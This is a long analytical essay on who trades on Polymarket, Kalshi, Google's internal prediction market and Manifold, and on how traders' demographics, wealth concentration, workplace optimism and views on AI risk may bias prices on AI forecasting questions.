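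Wallet counts suggest that the May figure is far too high as a measure of trading. If 15.7% of American adults traded on Polymarket, that would be about 42 million people. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) counted only 3.1 million wallets worldwide in nearly four years of trading on the international exchange. Polymarket's new American exchange has additional users, but it would need tens of millions of them to bring the total to 42 million.

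Careless answers probably explain part of the excess. Some members of online panels click through without reading, and four of the five answers to the May question counted as using Polymarket. If 10% of respondents picked answers at random, they would add 8 percentage points to reported use, and the rate among everyone else would be 8.6%. Four of the five answers to the March question also meant trading, so careless respondents would inflate the reported rates in both surveys.

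Answers to a basic civics question in the May survey support this explanation. Only 49.0% of reported users answered correctly, compared with 82.5% of nonusers. In the example, where about half the reported users are clicking at random, about 53% of reported users would answer correctly if the question had four options and genuine users knew as much as nonusers. The gap could have other causes, since reported use was highest among people under 50 and people with less education, who may know less about civics. But the sex ratio is also suspicious, because women were almost as likely as men to report using Polymarket (14.2% against 17.7%), whereas Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were overwhelmingly men.

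Navigator Research's *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* puts use among men aged 18 to 34 at 39%, more than three times the SSRS figure for sports trading in the same group. Users are young across the surveys, but the results are too inconsistent to show how many Americans trade. A profile of "users" that includes many people who have never traded is also weak evidence about the people whose trades set prices.

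### Whose money counts

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues found that the largest 1% of Polymarket wallets account for 79.2% of all trading. These roughly 31,000 wallets average $2.1 million in lifetime trades, while the other 99% average about $5,600. Trading is more concentrated among makers, who post offers and wait for someone to accept them, than among takers, who accept those offers. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that the top 1% of makers supplied 84.1% of maker volume, while the top 1% of takers supplied 69.7% of taker volume.

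Many of the biggest accounts are automated. A Washington Post analysis found that many of Polymarket's big winners looked like professionals using computers to place thousands or even millions of bets, according to FlowingData (2026). *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026), a study that tries to identify skilled traders, recorded 3.4 million orders from 971 selected wallets in about a week of October 2026. The average was about 3,500 orders per wallet, more than a person would likely place by hand.

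On Kalshi, professional firms supply many of the prices that ordinary users accept. Users can't post offers on parlays, which pay out only if several events all happen. Trading firms such as Susquehanna set the price, and the user accepts or rejects it, as Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* explains. Critics compare this to betting against a casino. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Kalshi's spokeswoman told NPR that market makers have no competitive advantage and must compete with thousands of others for each trade.

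Ordinary users lose money to these firms. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) analysed more than 400 million Kalshi trades and estimated that takers had lost $583.5 million by mid-May 2026, about 1.8% of the money traded. Sport accounted for $371.6 million of the losses. The estimate treats every taker as an ordinary user, although professionals also accept offers when they spot a bad price. If those professionals made money, ordinary takers lost more than $583.5 million.

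According to The American Prospect, another analysis of Kalshi data found that takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade, but that makers lost money in the exchange's early days, before institutional firms arrived. A small AI contract that professional firms ignore may still resemble early Kalshi, with amateurs on both sides.

Polymarket's profits are similarly lopsided. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits (*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*). The winners tended to post offers and the losers to accept them. The same researchers report in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) that about 40% of users came out ahead.

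Large profits aren't proof of skill. If people bet on coin tosses and only a few placed large bets, most of the winnings would still go to a few accounts. Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck among 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that they classified 3.1% as skilled traders and 0.1% as market makers, and that these two groups took more than 30% of the profits. Only 44% of the skilled traders were still classified as skilled when the researchers tested them on later data, so many of them may have been lucky.

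Gómez-Cram argues in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that an informed minority, rather than the crowd, makes the prices accurate. This is the marginal-trader hypothesis, with better data than the Iowa researchers had. But we can identify skilled traders only from resolved contracts, and skill at forecasting football or the price of Bitcoin may not carry over to AI.

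### Trading on the 2026 midterms

*How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that the midterm elections attracted $2.7 billion of trades on the two exchanges, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections. In August, *Gambling on Democracy* (ACDC, 2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket's midterm bettors had made 68% of the volume, and that ten wallets had made 17%. Those ten had bet on 91% of the races.

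Nobody is likely to have inside knowledge of nine in ten races, so the ten wallets seem more likely to belong to market makers, or to traders running one model across the whole country, than to insiders. They could belong to fewer than ten people. ACDC acknowledged that the traders might be excellent forecasters, but advised caution about the prices until the results were in.

After the election, the group found that more than half of the accounts had lost money and that the top 1% had taken 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million (CBS News, *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*). These figures don't show whether the prices were accurate, because some accounts will profit even if every price is badly wrong.

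Politics may affect large traders less than small ones. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues compared how wallets that had bought only Trump or only Harris contracts in September 2024 divided their other trading among 21 subjects in October. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the two groups differed by 0.278 among the smallest 5% of buyers, who had spent $1.09 or less, and by 0.073 among the largest 5%, who had spent at least $2,788.

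The researchers interpret this as a sign that people become less biased when more money is at stake, but the evidence is mixed. The contrast between large and small buyers held up when they counted every wallet equally, but it could be due to chance when they weighted wallets by money. They also measured which subjects people traded on, not which side they took, so two wallets could put the same share of their money into AI contracts and disagree completely about AI.

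### The French trader

In the autumn of 2024, a French former bank trader who called himself Théo used a handful of Polymarket accounts to buy more than $30 million of contracts on Trump. According to Crane and Strumpf, the economist Rajiv Sethi suspected that someone was trying to manipulate the price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Théo told the Wall Street Journal that he had no political agenda and was only trying to make money.

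Théo thought the polls were underestimating Trump, as they had in 2016 and 2020, because some Trump supporters were unwilling to tell a pollster how they would vote. To test this, he paid a polling company to ask people which candidate they expected their neighbours to support. A reluctant Trump voter can answer that question honestly without revealing their own vote. Théo said the results strongly favoured Trump, but he did not publish them.

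Théo fit the description of the traders that critics of the markets complained about: he was a wealthy foreign man who could not vote in the election. But he also paid for information that others didn't have and bet heavily on it, which is what a price-setting trader should do in theory. We can't tell how good the information was, because Trump's victory is consistent with both an excellent poll and a confident trader who got lucky.

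The anonymous site AI Trading Ranked (2026) puts Théo's profit at about $80 million and lists Fredi9999 as the second most profitable trader, with more than $30 million. Fredi9999 was one of Théo's own accounts. Studies that treat each wallet as a separate person make the same mistake on a larger scale, so Polymarket's money probably belongs to fewer people than their figures suggest.

Théo bought in a market with about $3.6 billion in trading volume, and Polymarket's Trump price stayed close to Kalshi's while he was buying. In a small market on the arrival of AGI, an equally confident trader could move the price with far less money.

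### Sport, marketing and foreign users

A sporting event can quickly change who trades. Kalshi handled $2.9 billion of World Cup trades in the first eleven days of the 2026 tournament. Chepkova reported that football markets on Polymarket passed $5 billion, compared with $138,000 of World Cup trading in 2022. Some newcomers had never gambled before. One Kalshi user told Fortune (2026) that the site was his "entrance into gambling". He began with a bet on a film's review score, moved on to baseball and lost more than $2,000 in six months.

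Most sports bettors probably never trade an AI contract. The median user in the Pew Research Center sample made about three-quarters of their trades on a single topic. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also found a sharp divide between sports and other subjects. Trading overlapped more than the subjects' sizes would predict in 24 of 28 pairs of sports subjects and 63 of 78 pairs of other subjects, but in only 2 of 104 pairs that combined the two. They noticed this pattern before testing it, so it needs confirmation in other data. If it is right, the sports boom has greatly changed the average trader on these exchanges but has had much less effect on who trades on AI.

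Marketing could skew the crowd more directly, because an influencer's followers tend to share the influencer's outlook. According to *Hedging Their Bets* (2026), a report by the anti-extremism campaign group GPAHE, Kalshi and Polymarket have paid far-right commentators, including Benny Johnson, Tim Pool and Dan Bongino, to promote them. Polymarket also partners with the YouTuber Logan Paul. Moneywise describes an audience that is mostly male and overlaps with sports betting, crypto and streaming.

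In an election market, users recruited through right-wing shows could create a preference skew. But new users who bet a few dollars at a time would have little influence on the price unless there were a great many of them. It is also unclear which way their views on AI would lean, because right-wing audiences include people who welcome rapid progress and people who distrust technology companies.

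Foreign users are probably a majority on Polymarket's international exchange, but Americans are a large minority despite the ban. The statistician Harry Crane estimated that they supplied about 30% of its volume between May 2025 and April 2026. His range was $10.6 billion to $26.7 billion, according to *Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket’s Banned Offshore Platform* (2026), a WIRED article. The exchange's total for the year was $55.6 billion, so the American share could be anywhere from 19% to 48%. (The higher range of $11 billion to $34 billion in Chepkova (2026), in *The CFTC’s New Rulebook Doesn’t Reach a $34 Billion Offshore Prediction Market*, covers all offshore exchanges.)

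Crane could not observe traders' locations, so he inferred them from when people traded and which events they bet on. He assumed that Americans bet more on American sport, so a basketball fan in Manila who bets during NBA games might be counted as American. An industry group that includes Kalshi paid for the study, although Crane kept editorial control. Kalshi has an interest in a high estimate because it argues that strict rules for American exchanges drive customers offshore. Still, this kind of approximation is common in finance, and even the low end of Crane's range represents a large amount of trading by people who aren't allowed on the site.

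Nationality can affect what traders expect. At one point, Americans on Polymarket had 53% of their volume on a US invasion of Iran, compared with 26% for the rest of the market, according to a CoinDesk article that LCX republished. A similar skew in beliefs could appear in AI markets, since Americans live closer to the leading companies. Overall, though, the Americans forecast about as well as everyone else. They backed the winning side 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for other traders, and their returns were almost the same.

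### What these traders believe about AI

None of these surveys or wallet studies reports what traders on Polymarket or Kalshi think about AI, so we don't know whether they expect AGI sooner than the public does or worry about it more. The studies also didn't test whether these traders are enthusiastic about technology, as the label "crypto-native professionals and gamblers" suggests.

Traders' demographics were a poor guide to how they bet on Kalshi in 2024, so it would be risky to infer their views on AI from their age and sex, although young men may well expect faster progress than older women do. A profile of all users is also the wrong one to use, because it mostly describes people who bet on sport and short-term price movements. Only 3,969 of about a million ordinary yes-or-no markets in *Polymarket-v1 Database* were about science and technology.

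A better study could use Polymarket's public records to find the wallets that trade on AI and check whether the same ones keep buying contracts that pay out if progress is fast. Some of those positions might be insurance or part of a trade on another exchange, so someone would have to ask the traders what they believe. An ordinary survey of users would almost certainly miss the largest 1% of traders, whose beliefs matter most for the price if AI contracts are as concentrated as the rest of Polymarket.

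## Google's internal market and its employees' optimism

Google ran a prediction market for its employees from April 2005 to September 2007. The traders were technology workers forecasting technology, much of it Google's own. Polymarket's records contain little information about its traders, but Google knew each trader's job, hiring date and desk location, so researchers could see which kinds of employees bet on good news for the company.

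*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) found that prices in Google's internal market leaned towards outcomes good for the company. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) compared this market with markets at Ford and at a basic-materials company referred to as Firm X. The detailed results below come from drafts of the two papers (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008; Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013). Bo Cowgill worked at Google and helped create its market before he became an economist.

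### How the market worked

All active employees and some contractors could trade. Of the 6,425 people with accounts, 1,463 traded at least once. These traders made up about 5% of the staff at Google's main sites over the period. Every quarter, each participant received the same amount of a play currency called Goobles. Each question had two to five possible answers, and a contract on the correct answer paid one Gooble.

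At the end of the quarter, Google converted Goobles into raffle tickets and gave away prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Each extra Gooble added the same chance of winning, whereas a single prize for the top trader would have encouraged people to gamble on longshots.

The 270 markets had 70,706 trades. A third of the questions were for fun, such as how critics would rate the third Star Wars prequel. A fifth were about demand for Google's products, such as the number of Gmail users at the end of the quarter. Another fifth were about outside events, such as whether Apple would release a Mac with an Intel chip. About a quarter were about the quality of Google's products or whether projects would finish on time.

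The traders were unrepresentative of Google's staff. Engineering staff were 1.7 times as common among them as in the whole company, and people who had taken part in a code review were 2.6 times as common. About 12% of traders subscribed to the company's poker mailing list, compared with 3% of all staff. Traders had also worked at Google longer than non-traders.

### How optimistic the prices were

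The researchers could tell which outcome was better for Google in 157 of the markets. They scored each contract from −1 for the worst outcome to +1 for the best, and estimated

payoff − price = a + b × optimism score

If prices were unbiased, b would be zero. Cowgill and colleagues estimated it at −0.105, which means contracts on the best outcome were overpriced by about 10 percentage points compared with neutral ones.

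The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. The table shows the estimates from Cowgill and Zitzewitz. A negative number means that contracts on good news for Google were priced too low.

| Kind of question | Markets | Overpricing of good news | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project completion | 38 | 24 points | Yes |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points | No |
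| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 points | No |
| Outside events | 42 | −11 points | Yes |

Google's traders were therefore too optimistic about their colleagues' deadlines and too pessimistic about how outside events would affect the company. The contrast between deadlines and quality is less certain, because the 2008 draft sorted the same internal questions differently and found a bias of around 20 points in both groups.

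The bias was most visible in questions with two answers. Counting each trade equally, the better outcome for Google traded at 46% on average but happened only 20% of the time. Google advised its staff to set objectives that they would meet about 65% of the time, so the traders were more sceptical than the company's planners but still too optimistic. In questions with five answers, the best outcome was not overpriced.

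Larger trades took place at less biased prices. When Cowgill and colleagues weighted trades by the number of contracts, the overall bias fell from 10 points to 4, and the remaining 4 points could be due to chance.

Bad luck is another possible explanation, since projects might have gone worse than any reasonable person would have expected. The researchers doubt this because Google's share price more than tripled during the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the bias was greatest. But the share price is weak evidence about deadlines, because a company can prosper while its projects run late.

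### Share prices and new employees

Daily movements in the share price are better evidence that the optimism was a mistake. After a day when Google's shares rose by 2%, roughly a typical daily move, the bias was 4.4 points larger than after a day with no change. The effect disappeared a day later. If good news had improved the projects' prospects, more of them would have succeeded and the gap between price and payoff would not have widened. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the pattern to company-wide mood swings.

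*Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, a later paper by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, reports a similar pattern at one company, where employees were more optimistic about the firm's performance on days when its shares rose. Share price changes had larger effects on mood and many kinds of behaviour among employees who had received more stock and options. Many employees of AI companies also hold stock, so their forecasts could move with their company's fortunes in the same way.

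Recently hired Google employees took more optimistic positions than longer-serving ones, but the difference was modest, about 0.05 to 0.07 per year of service on the scale from −1 to +1. Most new employees came straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest they may not yet have learned that company deadlines are goals rather than forecasts. If so, their optimism came as much from inexperience at work as from enthusiasm for technology.

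These results suggest that the over-representation of engineers did not cause the bias. Engineers were about as optimistic as other traders once the researchers accounted for office location and hiring date, and they earned higher returns. Since traders had worked at Google longer than non-traders, a representative sample of staff might have set even more optimistic prices. In the selection-gap model, the gap that mattered was probably between Google's employees and everyone else, but no outsiders traded in the market to provide a comparison.

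### Trades among neighbours

Employees who sat close together tended to take the same side of a trade. For each trade, Cowgill and colleagues tested whether the buyer sat closer than the seller to coworkers who already held the contract. A person with a coworker 10 feet away who held it was 12–20% more likely to be the buyer. The link weakened with distance, and people on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities. A five-foot partition between neighbouring desks made no difference.

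Sitting together seems to have made Google employees' trades more alike. The company's American employees changed desks about every 90 days, which allowed the researchers to compare past, present and future neighbours. Employees' trades resembled those of people who had sat near them three months earlier, but showed no clear link with those of people who would sit near them three months later. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that Google also seated some like-minded people together.

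Other relationships mattered less. Colleagues who turned to each other for professional advice traded somewhat alike, but friends did not. Most demographic similarities had no such effect either, though sharing a native language other than English did.

Shared opinions make a crowd less informative than its size suggests. Suppose n people make forecasts with equally large errors, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (rho). The variance of the average error, as a fraction of one person's, is

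ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.1, this fraction is 0.109, so the crowd is only about as reliable as nine independent forecasters. Adding more people cannot bring the fraction below 0.1. Google employees who sat near each other may have been sharing good information rather than the same mistakes, and the study did not test whether clusters of traders were less accurate. But people who follow AI through the same workplace or online forum probably share some good information and some mistakes.

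### Who corrected the prices

The optimism shrank over time. Cowgill and colleagues estimated it at 21 points in 2005, 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the published paper's conclusion that the biases had disappeared by the end of the sample. That conclusion relies on a straight-line trend through the whole period. The 2007 estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no bias or one as large as in 2005.

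Cowgill and Zitzewitz credit the improvement to experienced and successful traders, who bet against the biases, and to the departure of less skilled ones. Only 36% of Google's traders in one quarter traded again in the next, and those with better returns were more likely to stay. This process could give a small group of good forecasters control of the price.

Traders with high past returns took clearly more pessimistic positions and went on to earn high returns. More experienced traders, meaning those who had made more trades, were hardly less optimistic than others, although they did avoid overpriced favourites. The result for successful traders is hard to interpret, because someone who was always pessimistic about deadlines would have made money and looked skilled while prices were too high.

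Heavy trading did not correct the optimism within a market. In the 2013 draft, the bias was close to zero in a contract's first five trades and reached 16 points between the 101st and 200th trades. Only 46 of the 157 markets had a contract with that many trades, and those markets may have been unusual.

Much of the trading could not have corrected the employees' optimism. One employee wrote a program that took part in about half of all trades, often by selling every answer to a question at once when their combined price exceeded one Gooble. These trades push the combined price back toward one Gooble, but they don't lower the optimistic answer's price relative to the others.

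### The markets against the experts

The markets' forecasts were still more accurate than those of the companies' own experts. At Ford, traders forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and their average squared error was about 25% lower than that of the company's official forecaster. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two were equally accurate.

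Google had no official forecasts to compare with market prices, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred forecasts from the way questions were set up. A product manager or other expert had divided the possible results, such as the number of Gmail users, into ranges that looked equally likely, and the middle of these ranges served as the expert's forecast. Prices from the first day of trading had a 27% lower squared error than these forecasts. The experts may have put little effort into the task, since they were only helping to set up a question. In a similar comparison at Firm X, the market had an advantage of 8–9%.

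The Google comparison covers only demand for Google's products, where prices showed little optimism. The market was most biased about deadlines, and we don't know whether a project manager would have predicted those better than the market did.

### Forecasting one's own industry

Google's traders were numerate and close to the work, yet they overpriced their company's success. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that people may choose an employer partly because they are optimistic about its future, and the same is probably true of people who join AI companies. If the Google result carries over, AI researchers would be most likely to expect their own projects to succeed sooner than they will. The result gives much less reason to think they would overestimate progress elsewhere, because the optimism score measured good news for Google and cannot show whether the traders expected too much of technology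 in general.

The other two firms fit this distinction loosely. Ford asked staff in marketing, engineering and design whether proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would interest enough people in a focus group. Prices were about 11 points too high on average, and features that divided the staff seem never to have interested enough people. These results cover only 15 days of trading, and the researchers could not distinguish optimism from a general preference for buying. The published abstract mentions an optimism bias only at Google. Firm X's 57 hand-picked traders mostly forecast events outside the company, such as changes in commodity prices and unemployment, and showed almost no bias.

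Career motives complicate the comparison. Google displayed the prices on its intranet home page, so an employee could have bet on a project to make it look as if it was going well. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of trades and tended to bet optimistically, though the estimate for the team members alone is imprecise. Mood swings and the optimism of new employees suggest that traders also made sincere mistakes. Staff didn't always flatter management either, and traders correctly doubted that Google would fill a senior post.

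Companies also limit what their staff can forecast. Google excluded the objectives most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because traders might have learned inside information from the prices. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it predicted trouble with a project. The remaining questions may therefore not represent those that matter most to a company.

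Google started a second internal market in 2020, with questions on COVID-19, engineering milestones and emerging technology. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reported more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, and described forecasts on the first 200 probability questions as fairly accurate. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's blog series on forecasting, reported that the rewards were play money and a place on a leaderboard, and found the market's accuracy chart hard to interpret.

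A chart of this kind can also fail to show optimism. If good outcomes are priced 10 points too high and bad outcomes 10 points too low, the errors can cancel when the chart groups questions only by their probability. Finding the bias would require analyzing good and bad outcomes separately, as in the analysis of the first market.

The first market is a poor guide to how much bias would survive on a real-money venue. A trader who spotted a 20-point error could win little more than extra raffle tickets, and outsiders could not bet against the staff. On Kalshi in 2024, where traders could earn serious money, the link between local politics and trading faded among the most active traders. AI-company employees who trade on outside venues face active traders like these, though they may know more than their opponents about when a model will be released.

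Google's traders also learned the outcomes every three months, so they had regular chances to notice that they were too optimistic about deadlines. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2035 may wait years for comparable feedback.

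## Manifold's users and their views on AI

Many of Manifold's early users came from the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Members of this community were debating forecasting and the dangers of advanced AI long before ChatGPT. If traders' beliefs about AI bias prices anywhere, they are likely to do so on Manifold.

### How Manifold found its users

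Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, according to the background notes to a user's question on the site. Scott Alexander had given the team a grant, and he announced the launch to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Open Thread 211*. For a time, users could turn mana into real donations to charity. The Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, provided the first $500,000 for these donations. That movement overlaps heavily with the rationalists. Chen discussed the arrangement in the forum thread *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (2024).

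Manifold's conference, Manifest, draws on the same circle. The 2025 event took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus run by the team behind LessWrong. Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2025* (2025) lists Alexander, Nate Silver and the economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, among the guests. In an October 2023 letter, Manifold told investors that Manifest had interested important people but had not brought in daily users.

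Manifold's largest burst of growth up to that point came in the summer of 2023, from a topic outside AI. People were arguing online about whether a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, and Manifold already had questions about it. In August, Manifold reported that the site had attracted 277,000 visitors in 30 days and peaked at 3,500 daily users.

In January 2025 Manifold planned a "sportsbook for everything" aimed at the mass market. Two months later it told investors that it would recruit from technology and finance instead, because recruiting more widely "could dilute our user base", and that it aimed to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. Stephen Grugett, the chief executive, wrote that a significant fraction of active users worked at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Jane Street. He gave no figures, and he was writing to investors whose money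 he wanted to keep. If he was right, some of the people trading on Manifold's AI questions help build the systems those questions are about.

### What users believe

The most detailed evidence on users' opinions is a survey by the blog plasmabloggin, whose philosophy results appear in *Survey Results Pt. 4*. The post is undated, but one respondent discusses "early ChatGPT" in the past tense, which suggests the survey took place in 2023 or later. About 150 people chose to take part. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by even more than the author expected, and the sex ratio was more skewed than in an earlier user survey.

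The rationalist community's influence is clearest in respondents' answers to Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A highly reliable machine has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the open one. Among professional philosophers, taking both boxes is slightly more popular than taking one. LessWrong's users tend to favour taking only the closed box, and 129 of Manifold's respondents agreed, while 13 would take both and 11 were undecided. On questions where rationalists have no well-known position, such as whether the past and future exist, respondents divided much as philosophers do.

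The survey also asked for general opinions on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The author published the answers without counting them. There are about 121, and a rough sort by how dangerous each person thought AI was gives these totals:

| View of the danger | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An existential threat, or disaster is likely | 40 | 33% |
| Serious or worrying, without a clear view on extinction | 19 | 16% |
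| Extinction is possible but unlikely | 8 | 7% |
| Not existential, exaggerated, far off or no concern | 29 | 24% |
| No clear view, including jokes | 25 | 21% |

Several answers were borderline, so each total could change by a few. Ten people volunteered a probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Their figures ranged from 2% to 90%, and half were 35% or higher, though the figures covered different periods and conditions.

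Manifold's users therefore don't all expect catastrophe, and people on both sides of an AI question can trade with each other. But many of them have learned about AI from the same few sources. Two respondents endorsed the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Some of the sceptics also framed their answers as replies to him or to the rationalists. Shared reading could make users' errors correlated even when their conclusions differ, just as sitting together may have made errors correlated at Google.

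The table covers only people who chose to take a long survey, and some of them skipped the alignment question, perhaps because it didn't interest them. It also counts each respondent equally, as the survey didn't record how much mana each person had. Views on AI's danger are also an unreliable guide to trades on timing, since someone who expects AGI in 2030 may be relaxed about it, while someone who expects it in 2080 may be terrified.

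Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), a survey of the blog's readers, is a larger but less direct source of evidence. Of its 5,975 respondents, 7.4% viewed Donald Trump favourably, up from 4.3% a year earlier, and 28% owned cryptocurrency. Trump's low support fits the shortage of Republicans on Manifold. The published highlights don't cover AI or the use of Manifold, and readers who like to bet may differ from those who don't.

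### How mana weights opinions

A new user starts with 1,000 mana. The automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts the price after each purchase, determines how far this amount can move a price. In a simple version, the program holds y Yes contracts and n No contracts, quotes a price of n / (y + n), and keeps the product y × n constant.

Suppose the program starts with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No contracts, so the price is 50%. A newcomer spends 1,000 mana on Yes. The program converts the mana into 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No contracts and keeps the No contracts, which raises n to 2,000. To restore the product to 1,000,000, it must reduce y to 500, so it gives the newcomer the 1,000 new Yes contracts and 500 of its own. The price is now 2,000 / 2,500, or 80%. Someone who still believes 50% can push the price back to 50% for 500 mana and expect a profit. One trader can therefore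 easily distort the price of a small question, but another trader who notices can correct it for little mana.

*Manifold Markets* (2024), a blog post by an experienced trader, argues that prices stay too close to 50% because Manifold appears to start every question there and traders spread their attention across too many questions to move the prices. One example was a question on whether doctors would master head transplants within ten years, priced at 7%. Betting against it looked almost certain to win, but a bet of 93 mana would earn only 7 over a decade. An unlikely AI breakthrough could stay overpriced for the same reason, even if no trader thought it likely.

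A trader with a large balance can also deliberately keep a price from falling. Suppose one posts a standing offer to spend 100,000 mana on Yes at 30% in a question about AI that resolves in ten years. The offer covers 333,333 contracts, and anyone who disagrees must stake 0.7 mana to take the other side of each. The price therefore can't fall below 30% until sceptics have staked 233,333 mana, the starting balances of 233 new users. If the true chance is 10%, their expected return is 29%, or about 2.5% a year, and most of them could do better on a question that resolves next month. The trader who posted the offer can expect to lose two-thirds of the stake, but only when the question resolves in ten years.

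Manifold's defence against such traders is that mana has to be won. According to *Manifold Markets*, competent traders accumulate enough mana to dominate newcomers, so most prices reflect the views of people with a good record. A frequent trader who posts as "Manifold user" gave some support for this in a forum debate after the site changed its rules in 2024, reporting that leading question-writers who were also top traders had about ten times the wealth of those who weren't.

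Some Manifold users became rich on the site without forecasting much. Manifold used to pay generous bonuses to users who wrote popular questions. Other users profited from "whalebait", questions about how much rich traders would spend on the question itself. One of these, a contest called Whales vs Minnows, once accounted for half the profit of the site's top trader. According to a Manifold user, the contest's biggest winner later lost everything on bad predictions, while the runner-up ranked third on ordinary questions. Manifold now hides whalebait, and since 2024 it has required question writers to fund their own market makers.

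Loans let users trade again without waiting for a question to resolve, so they matter most for questions that take years, as many AI questions do. Manifold stopped lending in 2024 but later resumed, and Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) set out new terms in January 2026. Users could borrow up to 100% of their net worth in total and up to 5% of it on any one question. Besides free daily loans, the site offered larger ones at 0.03% interest a day, which soon required a paid subscription. That interest compounds to 39% over three years, so a trader who borrowed for that long to bet against an AI event priced at 10% would lose money even if right, because the bet would earn only 11%.

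Manifold briefly paid 5% annual interest on open positions, which made long-term bets more attractive, but stopped after users created fake questions to collect it. One user warned that a cap on total loans without interest would push people towards short-term questions. Another, with about 121,000 mana, had reached the cap and couldn't invest in a three-year question that offered a return of more than 5%. When free loans had run out earlier, this trader had raised the minimum profit worth trading for from 1.8% to 4%, which left larger errors uncorrected. The trader bet mostly on American politics, but mana won there carries just as much weight when bet on a question about AI.

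### The cash-prize period

Manifold experimented with real money between 2024 and early 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that the site's growth and revenue had been weak. In spring 2024, the company announced a sweepstakes model, a way of offering cash prizes without the licences that gambling requires, and it introduced the prizes in the following months.

Manifold added a second version of selected questions that traded in sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* explains that the two versions shared a page, a description and a comment section. Users could trade in sweepcash only if they were in the United States, passed an identity check and did not live in Washington DC.

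Manifold's mana and cash markets come close to an ideal experiment, because the question and the website stayed the same while the stakes changed. If Manifold's users were biased towards fast AI progress and trading for cash corrected that bias, cash prices on AI questions should have been lower than mana prices and closer to the outcomes. Manifold's letters to investors discuss usage and revenue but don't compare the two sets of prices. The cash traders were also a subset of the same users, so a belief they all shared could have affected both sets of prices.

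In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, the economists Rasooly and Rozzi planned a different experiment on the cash questions, in which they would place random bets and check whether other traders reversed the price changes. Random bets contain no information, so a lasting change would show that Manifold's traders failed to correct even arbitrary errors. The published plan doesn't include results.

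The experiment ended in March 2025. Only cash questions due to close before 3 March stayed open, and users had until 28 March to withdraw their money, according to *Sweepstakes are here*, a notice Manifold posted on a question about an AI benchmark. Grugett told investors that fewer people had used the cash questions than he had hoped, that the questions made the site confusing, and that people associated Manifold too strongly with play money. He also thought the new Trump administration's lighter regulation would favour established exchanges such as Kalshi.

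The usage figures don't isolate the effect of the prizes. Manifold had over 2,000 daily users in March 2024. Monthly sales of mana then rose from $10,000 to $150,000 around the presidential election, which drew people to every prediction market. On 14 March 2025, as the cash questions were closing, the number of daily traders fell to a record low of 886. Yet that month Grugett reported that activity and the share of newcomers who stayed were rising for the first time in months. The company had also cut the value of mana, stopped lending and changed its fees in 2024, any of which could have driven people away.

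Cash prizes evidently failed to attract a large and lasting group of new users. The Manifold team tried real money again in February 2026, when it launched MNX, a separate exchange where people can bet on AI benchmarks, the price of computing power and the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Manifold spin off MNX*. MNX may draw away people who want to bet money on AI, leaving Manifold with a larger share of people who forecast for fun.

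### Accuracy, and whether prices lean

Manifold's users can care about accuracy even though mana has no cash value. One user treated mana as a measure of forecasting skill and worried that the 2026 loan rules would make prices less accurate. Other users partly agree with critics who argue that Manifold is a social network whose users have little reason to be accurate. One wrote a question on Manifold about the idea that it is "secretly a social media site", and a trader annoyed by the loan rules complained that the site had begun to feel like a job, when the point was to have fun.

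Manifold's measured accuracy is better than its critics suggest. Manifold reports that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. One Manifold user checked questions from July 2023 onwards with an independent tool and found no consistent error, although the site's full history shows an older bias towards Yes. This user is a partisan of the site, but anyone can repeat the check. The same user objected to comparing Manifold's overall Brier score with that of Metaculus, because Manifold's includes thousands of obscure questions that hardly anyone traded.

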